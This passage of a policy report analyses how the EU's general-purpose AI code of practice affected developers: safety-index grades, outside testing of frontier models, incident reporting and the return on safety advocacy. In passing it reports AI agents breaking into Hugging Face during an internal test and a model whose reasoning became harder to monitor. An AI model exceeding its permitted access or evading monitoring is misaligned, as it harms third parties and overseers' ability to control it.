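| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | No | D+ (1.32) | D | C- |
| Z.ai | No | D- (0.88) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | F (0.65) | D | D |
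| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

The five signatories average 1.59 and the four others 0.89. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind account for the whole difference, and they were already ahead in the previous edition. Of the companies graded both times, only Meta, which had refused to sign, improved.

The grades do not show that signing has no effect. They include subjects outside the code, such as military use, which the institute added to the index in this edition. Signing the code is also one of the 37 indicators, which slightly favours signatories. More importantly, the AI Act also binds non-signatories such as Meta. If the AI Office persuades them to match the code, the gap between the groups will shrink because the rules are working.

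The low scores of Mistral and xAI are harder to discount. The institute found no published safety framework from Mistral. This is not necessarily a breach, because the code often allows a company to keep its framework private and Mistral may not have a model with systemic risk. xAI has published a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, although creating that link is the main purpose of the code's tiers.

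The result for documentation is similarly weak. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared how well developers document 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. Signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories did better on how to use and deploy a model (63.0% against 46.8%), but worse on training data (45.1% against 51.2%) and on computing and energy (5.6% against 16.7%). One reason is that more of the non-signatories' models are openly downloadable, which requires more documentation.

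This comparison is more relevant to the code's transparency chapter than to safety. It is consistent with Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data*, which found some months before enforcement began that leading commercial developers described their training data only in broad terms, while Hugging Face had published detailed templates.

### External evaluation in three releases

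External evaluation is the best single duty on which to look for a change, because neither Article 55 nor California's law requires it. The index summarises what three signatories disclosed about biological, chemical and cyber tests:

| | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical tests | Eleven expert testers, not clearly independent | SecureBio and the US government's CAISI | Unnamed outside evaluators; early results of a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories |
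| Cyber tests | UK AI Security Institute | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the security company Irregular | Unnamed outside evaluators |
| Did the company release the version it last tested? | Yes | Yes | No, but it described the later changes |

OpenAI comes closest to following the code on cyber offence and biology, naming outside evaluators for both. Anthropic's summary is clear about cyber offence, where the UK institute simulated an attack on a company network. It is less clear about biology because it leaves open whether the nine biologists and two chemists were independent or working for Anthropic, which matters under the code.

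Some of the evidence for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from a report on its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro. The code lets a company skip new outside tests if a model is similarly safe, but Google's additional tests found stronger cyber abilities in the newer model. That makes it hard to rely on the old cyber evaluation alone, unless the increase was trivial.

The summaries do not make clear whether the testers had enough time or depended financially on the company. In its 2026 survey, the institute added questions about financial ties, so it evidently saw the same gap.

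They also do not show that the code caused the testing. OpenAI writes that it has brought in outsiders "for years", and Anthropic lists the two government institutes and METR as organisations it has worked with under its voluntary commitments. A better test is whether developers that did little before now do more. xAI's model card for Grok 4.1 mainly reports scores on question sets and a cyber benchmark. The index records no mention of biological or cyber risk tests for Mistral Large 3. Both companies may have done more in private, but by June 2026 the code had not brought their public reporting up to the level of the other three.

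OpenAI also does more on this point than its framework requires. Under the framework, the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", for example when a model approaches a new risk tier. Under the code, a clearly more capable model needs outside testing for most risks even if it stays within its tier. The word "may" fits California's weaker rule better. OpenAI could have promised Europeans more, though a document written for both laws can hardly be precise about either.

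### What outsiders cannot see

The Model Reports that would answer many of these questions go to the AI Office in confidence. The institute concedes that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it cannot verify companies' claims, such as how well they protect their models against theft. The 2025 international report cites a study that found developers had kept their earlier voluntary promises about preventing theft less well than any others. The code's security rules are among its most detailed, so its largest effect could be on security, where nobody outside the companies and the AI Office can observe it.

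Even published results are hard to compare, because companies choose how to count them. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task in a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but a company that counted refusals as failures would make the same model appear less dangerous. OpenAI also reported in the card that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's good behaviour, and decided for itself how much loss of monitoring was too much.

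Incident reporting provides rare evidence of developers' conduct, not just their documents. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident, named after a public library of software packages. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act leaves some doubt about how serious an incident must be to require a report, so OpenAI may not have broken it. But the code was supposed to reduce such doubts, and OpenAI's own framework has a procedure for deciding what to report. Either OpenAI misapplied the rules or the rules don't cover some incidents that officials want to know about.

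The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes the effectiveness of safety frameworks in general as uncertain, partly because there are no standardised external audits. The AI Office could reduce this uncertainty without revealing trade secrets, for instance by publishing how many signatories used outside evaluators for each of the four risks and how many claimed an exception.

### The case for industry-led standards

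In September 2026, as governments asked about the hacking incidents, leading developers called for a larger industry role in setting safety standards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that fast-changing industry practice, developed alongside government oversight, could address cyber risks and prevent a "race to the bottom" (Borak, 2026, *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). They also wanted companies to coordinate the pace of development. Nine days later, *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (Euronews, 2026) reported that OpenAI put more weight on legislation.

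The developers have a good argument about test methods, which go out of date as quickly as the code's drafters feared. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of 35 hacking exercises from Cybench, a well-known benchmark, at the first attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that the latest models had mastered nearly all tests of this type. The people who run such tests every week are likely to notice that they are out of date before a regulator does.

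They have a weaker argument about how strict the standards should be. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Even a standard that combined the best practices of all twelve companies would have scored only 54% on criteria drawn from other dangerous industries. Coordination could prevent a race to the bottom if every important developer joined and someone checked that they complied. But four of the leading companies had just loosened their pledges to pause, and Anthropic argued for SB 53 in December 2025 on the grounds that a law stops companies from quietly abandoning their commitments when competition intensifies.

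Critics of the code also complain that it already copies too much from the companies. Martino Lena argues that even the meaning of "frontier" still partly depends on the providers' own criteria. She wants the next revision of the code to adopt her public classification of companies' choices and put the regulator in charge of it.

The code has probably changed so little at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind because it copied their existing practices. A rule modelled on the most careful companies mainly helps by stopping them from weakening their practices and by making the others catch up. An industry-led standard would have the same limitation and be harder to enforce. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could probably write one that would be demanding for xAI and Mistral, but they would have little reason to make it demanding for themselves.

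## What AI safety advocates gained from the process

AI safety advocates, who worry mainly about large-scale harm from the most capable models, put money, staff and some well-known researchers into the code. They may have gained less than its text suggests, because the leading developers already did much of what it asks. Whether this was a good use of those resources depends on how much of the result the advocates caused and what else they could have done.

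### What went in

Five organisations appear repeatedly in the history of the code: the Future of Life Institute, The Future Society, SaferAI, Pour Demain and CeSIA. Between them, they followed the drafting, signed open letters and graded developers' safety work. CeSIA began by creating training camps, which have since run about a dozen times worldwide, according to *Announcing CeSIA*.

SaferAI's finances give some idea of the scale. Its page on Manifund, a website where individual grantmakers fund projects, names six people in senior roles. The executive director, Siméon Campos, drew no salary and lived on other grants. SaferAI wanted another $300,000, mainly for researchers, and thought it could use more than €2 million in total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* lists opportunities to give a further $70,000 and $240,000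 to SaferAI, and $40,000 and $160,000 to The Future Society. These figures are not the groups' budgets.

Funders also paid to train people for European policy work. Good Ventures, a foundation that publishes the grants, reports that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended $1,493,840 for the Talos Network, which prepares people for such careers. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* lists another $461,069 in January 2025, partly for a seven-month EU fellowship. The two grants total just under $2 million. One AI policy think tank received nearly six times as much, $11.5 million over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave about $29 million to AI projects in 2025, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

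These grants paid for general support or training, so nobody can work out from them what the code cost. SaferAI says it can't publish a full list of its funders, but that they include institutions and private donors from the AI safety field. The Future of Life Institute funds other groups as well as doing its own work, and its *2025 Grants* covers only some of what it gave that year.

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who worked on systemic risk may have been the most valuable contribution. If each spent a third of their time on the code for nine months, that makes

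9 × 1/3 × 9/12 = 2.25 years of work.

The experts' time cost little money, but few people could have replaced them. The AI Office chose them as independent experts, not as delegates of any campaign, so it is debatable whether their time counts as a resource the advocates spent. GovAI, where vice-chair Markus Anderljung had worked, received $2.8 million from the same philanthropic source in June 2025, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI*. The final text was nearly ready by then, so the grant can hardly have paid for the drafting.

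### What came out

Advocates got a good part of what they asked for in the code, and less of what they asked for around it.

| Demand | Who made it | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory outside testing | Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and others, June 2025 | Mostly obtained, with two exceptions |
| Published safety documents | SaferAI, CeSIA, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others, July 2025 | Summaries, only where necessary |
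| No delay to the AI Act | The Future Society and others, July 2025 | Obtained for frontier models, lost for high-risk systems |
| 100 staff in the AI safety unit | Hinton, Russell and others, June 2025 | 38 in July 2026 |
| Use of all enforcement powers | The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, November 2026 | Only requests for information announced |

Some advocates were satisfied before the final round. In spring 2025, *The EU is asking for feedback on frontier AI regulation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, urged safety researchers to comment before vague duties became empty paperwork. A commenter from a safety organisation replied that safety was not under-represented in the EU, and that colleagues were "generally happy" with the third draft because loss of control was among the compulsory risks. The post's author was less satisfied because the draft did not mention interpretability,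 the study of what happens inside a model. The commenter thought interpretability methods were still too immature to be compulsory.

The clearest defeat for safety advocates was the loss of whistleblower protection. In *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos called this one of the code's biggest failures, because the drafters had kept the protection in three versions and then cut it from the last. He suspected pressure from a large company but was not sure. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblowing channel, but this does not restore the companies' promise not to retaliate.

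ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* adds that the code doesn't require approval before a model is released and fails to address risks from models that companies use internally. The Dutch group still considered the code a broadly positive step. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, the complaint about internal models looks like the most important of these criticisms.

A provision that matches advocates' demands may be in the code for other reasons. The second draft already expected companies to use outside evaluators, six months before Hinton and Russell's letter asked for them. Similarly, the Commission had ruled out a pause five days before the letter opposing one. Advocates may have achieved more in working groups and private conversations than in letters, but outsiders can't check that.

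Some of the people involved now have official roles. The members of the AI Act's Scientific Panel nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. Ó hÉigeartaigh is a professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel*. The panel also includes three of the code's drafters and Adam Gleave, the grantmaker who supported SaferAI on Manifund. Rights groups gained a position too. The Advisory Forum's members elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of two co-chairs, Uuk reports. Her organisation coordinated the civil society letter of March 2025.

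The panel has some influence. If a third of its members agree, it can ask the Commission to send a developer a request for information, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The panel has 60 members, so this takes 20 of them. The AI Office can refuse, but it would be turning down experts the Commission appointed.

These appointments improve the quality of advice more than they benefit any organisation. The European Commission appoints members in a personal capacity, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. An expert who used to criticise weak safety tests in public may now have to keep the best evidence private. The appointments also show how small the field is, which makes the declarations of interest the Commission publishes more important.

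### A rough estimate for external evaluation

The return on advocates' work on a single provision can be written as

return = (Δp × e × m) / C.

Here Δp is the increase in the chance that the provision was adopted, e is the chance that the AI Office enforces it, m is its effect on practice if enforced, and C is the cost. For external evaluation, m can be the number of extra frontier models that get adequate outside testing.

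All the numbers that follow are assumptions. Suppose developers release ten new frontier models a year in the EU that need outside testing. If the rule raises the share tested adequately by 30 percentage points over five years, then

m = 10 × 5 × 0.30 = 15 models.

Suppose advocates spent 20 years of working time on the code, at €100,000 a year, and a quarter of it went on external evaluation. The cost is then €0.5 million. If they raised the chance of adoption by ten points, and enforcement is as likely as not, the return is

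(0.10 × 0.50 × 15) / 0.5 = 1.5 extra models per €1 million,

or about €670,000 for each additional model with adequate outside testing. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Pessimistic | Central | Optimistic | Extra models per €1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in chance of adoption | 2 points | 10 points | 40 points | 0.3 to 6.0 |
| Chance of enforcement | 25% | 50% | 80% | 0.75 to 2.4 |
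| Extra models tested if enforced | 3 | 15 | 30 | 0.3 to 3.0 |
| Cost | €2 million | €0.5 million | €0.25 million | 0.4 to 3.0 |

The result is the product of three factors, and the advocates' influence on adoption changes it most because it has the widest plausible range. The low figure makes sense if the chairs would have written and defended the rule without any campaign. The high figure makes sense if the rule, which companies did object to, would otherwise have been dropped like the performance indicators and the fixed security benchmark.

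The answer depends partly on whether the chairs count as advocates. If they do, an increase of 40 points is easy to believe, and including a quarter of their 2.25 years adds only about €56,000 to the cost, which would give a return of about 5.4 models per €1 million. If they don't, the outside groups can claim credit only for what they added to the work of people who already largely agreed with them.

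The most pessimistic and most optimistic estimates differ by a factor of about 5,000, so the formula can't show that the work was worth the money. It also leaves out some benefits. For example, a company may hire outside evaluators because it signed the code, whether or not anyone enforces it. On the other hand, testing a model does not make it safe, and the formula counts a test that stops a dangerous release the same as one whose results nobody reads.

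### The dispute over where to work

People concerned about advanced AI were debating whether EU policy mattered while the Act was still a proposal. *Is the European Union relevant for AGI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for working on EU policy, partly because the EU was then writing its AI rules. In a discussion on the same forum, *Will the EU regulations on AI matter*, one writer liked several ideas in the proposal but feared that every compromise would make them worse. For frontier safety, this fear proved wrong about the law, because lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations. It was partly right about the code, which lost some of its firmer measures before the final text.

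Campos makes the strongest case that advocates gained a lot for their effort. He was surprised that the company representatives he spoke to cared so much more about the code than about voluntary promises such as those made in Seoul. He thinks companies rarely hate safety but have other priorities, and that a law moves safety up the list. He also expects a lasting benefit for researchers. The code often requires "state-of-the-art" methods, so if an outsider develops a better test, the AI Office could ask companies to use it within perhaps 8 to 12 months. Before the code, the outsider had to persuade each company separately.

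His view deserves some weight because he talks to the companies, but he expects the code to increase demand for risk estimation and modelling, and SaferAI develops methods for both. In August 2025 he guessed that companies would have to fulfil about 75% of the commitments by mid-2026. Public evidence from that time shows more clearly that companies produced new documents than that they changed their conduct.

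The opposite view is that the code mostly repeats what companies did anyway. The commenter on LessWrong who defended the code said that, apart from copyright, most of it was in line with companies' own safety policies, which made signing more reasonable. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the third draft with companies' existing commitments and practices. Campos was one of its eight authors. Advocates can use such comparisons to argue that a rule is realistic, but not to prove that it will change a great deal.

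Campos's answer is that each company picked the practices it liked and none was best at everything. SaferAI's scores for twelve safety frameworks support this, since a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored well above any one of the frameworks. The code could therefore improve companies' practices without any new ideas, if it made each company adopt what the others already do. Campos expected it to improve the best companies more than the worst, which would do as little as they could get away with.

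A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion doubted that EU rules would affect frontier AI at all, because American and Chinese companies could leave the EU or keep their latest models out if the rules became a burden. The sceptic argued that the rules would then do no good. If AI turned out to be hard to control, someone would build a dangerous system elsewhere and Europeans would suffer with everyone else, and if it turned out to be easy to control, Europe would only fall behind.

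The argument depends on companies choosing to leave the European market, but so far the main American developers have accepted the safety chapter. A weaker version, that a company may delay or restrict a model in Europe, is harder to dismiss after EU officials had trouble getting access to Claude Mythos. The sceptic was also thinking of a race so fast that companies would care little about access to a market of hundreds of millions of people. In that case, a campaign in California might fail too, because companies would fight any rule that slowed them down.

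One objection is that some of the people involved could have done technical research instead. This applies more to the chairs, several of whom are leading scientists, than to the policy staff in Brussels. But Charbel-Raphael, who works with CeSIA, argues in *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform* that the bottleneck is political will, not research. The post cites a poster by Kunal Singh and Stephen Casper that traced 185 published test findings about named AI companies and found that only one led to binding government action. Charbel-Raphael concludes that another safety evaluation now has very little value.

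Other forum users replied that evaluations have uses besides alarming politicians, such as deciding whether a company should release a model. One pointed out that a rule requiring models' reasoning to be monitorable would need a good test of monitorability. Both sides could be right about the code. If published findings rarely lead to action, publishing more won't help much, but a rule that obliges a company to act on an unacceptable result makes each test more valuable. Advocates who worked on that rule may have done more for technical research than they would have by running a few more tests.

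The argument for working in US states instead is stronger on some subjects than others. California's law does more than the code to make companies publish their frameworks, and Campos himself wanted other jurisdictions, including the US, to go further on transparency and whistleblowers. The EU was the better place to seek a requirement for external evaluation, because California has none and its fines are too small to do much to enforce one.

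Campaigning for outside testing in both the EU and the American states would also bring less than twice the benefit of campaigning in one, because a good evaluation of a model can serve both regulators. The American rule would matter most if the European one failed, so work in the states is useful insurance but would have been a poor reason to skip Brussels. Advocates are hard to move between the two, since someone who knows how EU standards bodies work may be of little use in Sacramento.

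If the code influenced other countries, advocates would have gained more from it than estimates for Europe alone suggest. Chatham House thought in August 2025 that the EU's rules offered vital lessons, even as many countries were moving away from binding regulation. But there is little sign that American legislators have copied the code, so advocates have little reason to count on this benefit yet.

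Gleave decided to give SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. He praised its reputation and contacts but did not claim that it was the best use of additional money, because he had not searched widely for alternatives. He also worried that fast growth and inexperienced leadership would strain the organisation. According to the funding page, many of SaferAI's initiatives could fail even if it did them well, because companies lobby hard against safety standards.

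### The cost of keeping the gains

Even if helping to draft the code was worth the effort, advocates have to keep working to get the benefit. In *From Code to Compliance*, Prović (2025) wrote a week after the code was published that its success would depend on political will and the capacity to enforce it. ALLAI thought it would depend on how rigorously signatories kept their promises.

The earlier numbers show why work on enforcement may now be the better investment. The code exists, so new spending no longer has to improve the chance of adoption. If a campaign raised the chance of enforcement from 50% to 55%, it would add

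0.05 × 15 = 0.75 adequately tested models.

That is as much as the whole drafting effort achieved in the central case (0.10 × 0.50 × 15), where advocates raised the chance of adoption by ten percentage points and the adopted rule had a 50% chance of being enforced. If the campaign cost less than €0.5 million, it would be more cost-effective than the drafting effort. However, influencing a cautious Commission may be harder than influencing sympathetic drafters, and five points could be optimistic.

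Some of this work gets little attention. On 19 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute commented on a draft regulation about the procedures the Commission must follow when it enforces the rules on AI systems. Its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), by Risto Uuk and Eliška Andrš, asked for better protection of third parties who give the Commission information. A researcher or customer who fears exposure may never come forward.

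*Musings from a lawyer turned AI safety researcher* argues that many of the people who apply the rules inside companies have had little contact with AI safety and may take it to mean a routine security test of a chatbot. The author is preparing a seminar on frontier AI and law with ML4Good, which grew out of CeSIA's training camps. The seminar seems sensible, since a company's lawyers will often decide what "appropriate" or "adequate" means long before an official asks.

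The next big contest will probably be over technical standards. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies while other bodies write those standards. The Future of Life Institute expects the standards in August 2027 or later. A standard for frontier models would replace the code, so a weak one could undo much of what advocates won. SaferAI has a head of standards, but the large developers can send many more people to the meetings and keep sending them for longer.

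Advocates' funding is also insecure. The *Annual Report 2025* of CFG, a European think tank with a programme on advanced AI, describes how the organisation has begun to widen its range of funders so that it can last. Members of the Scientific Panel serve renewable terms of only two years. A small non-profit may lose its only specialist when a grant runs out, whereas a company can keep the same lawyers on a file for a decade.
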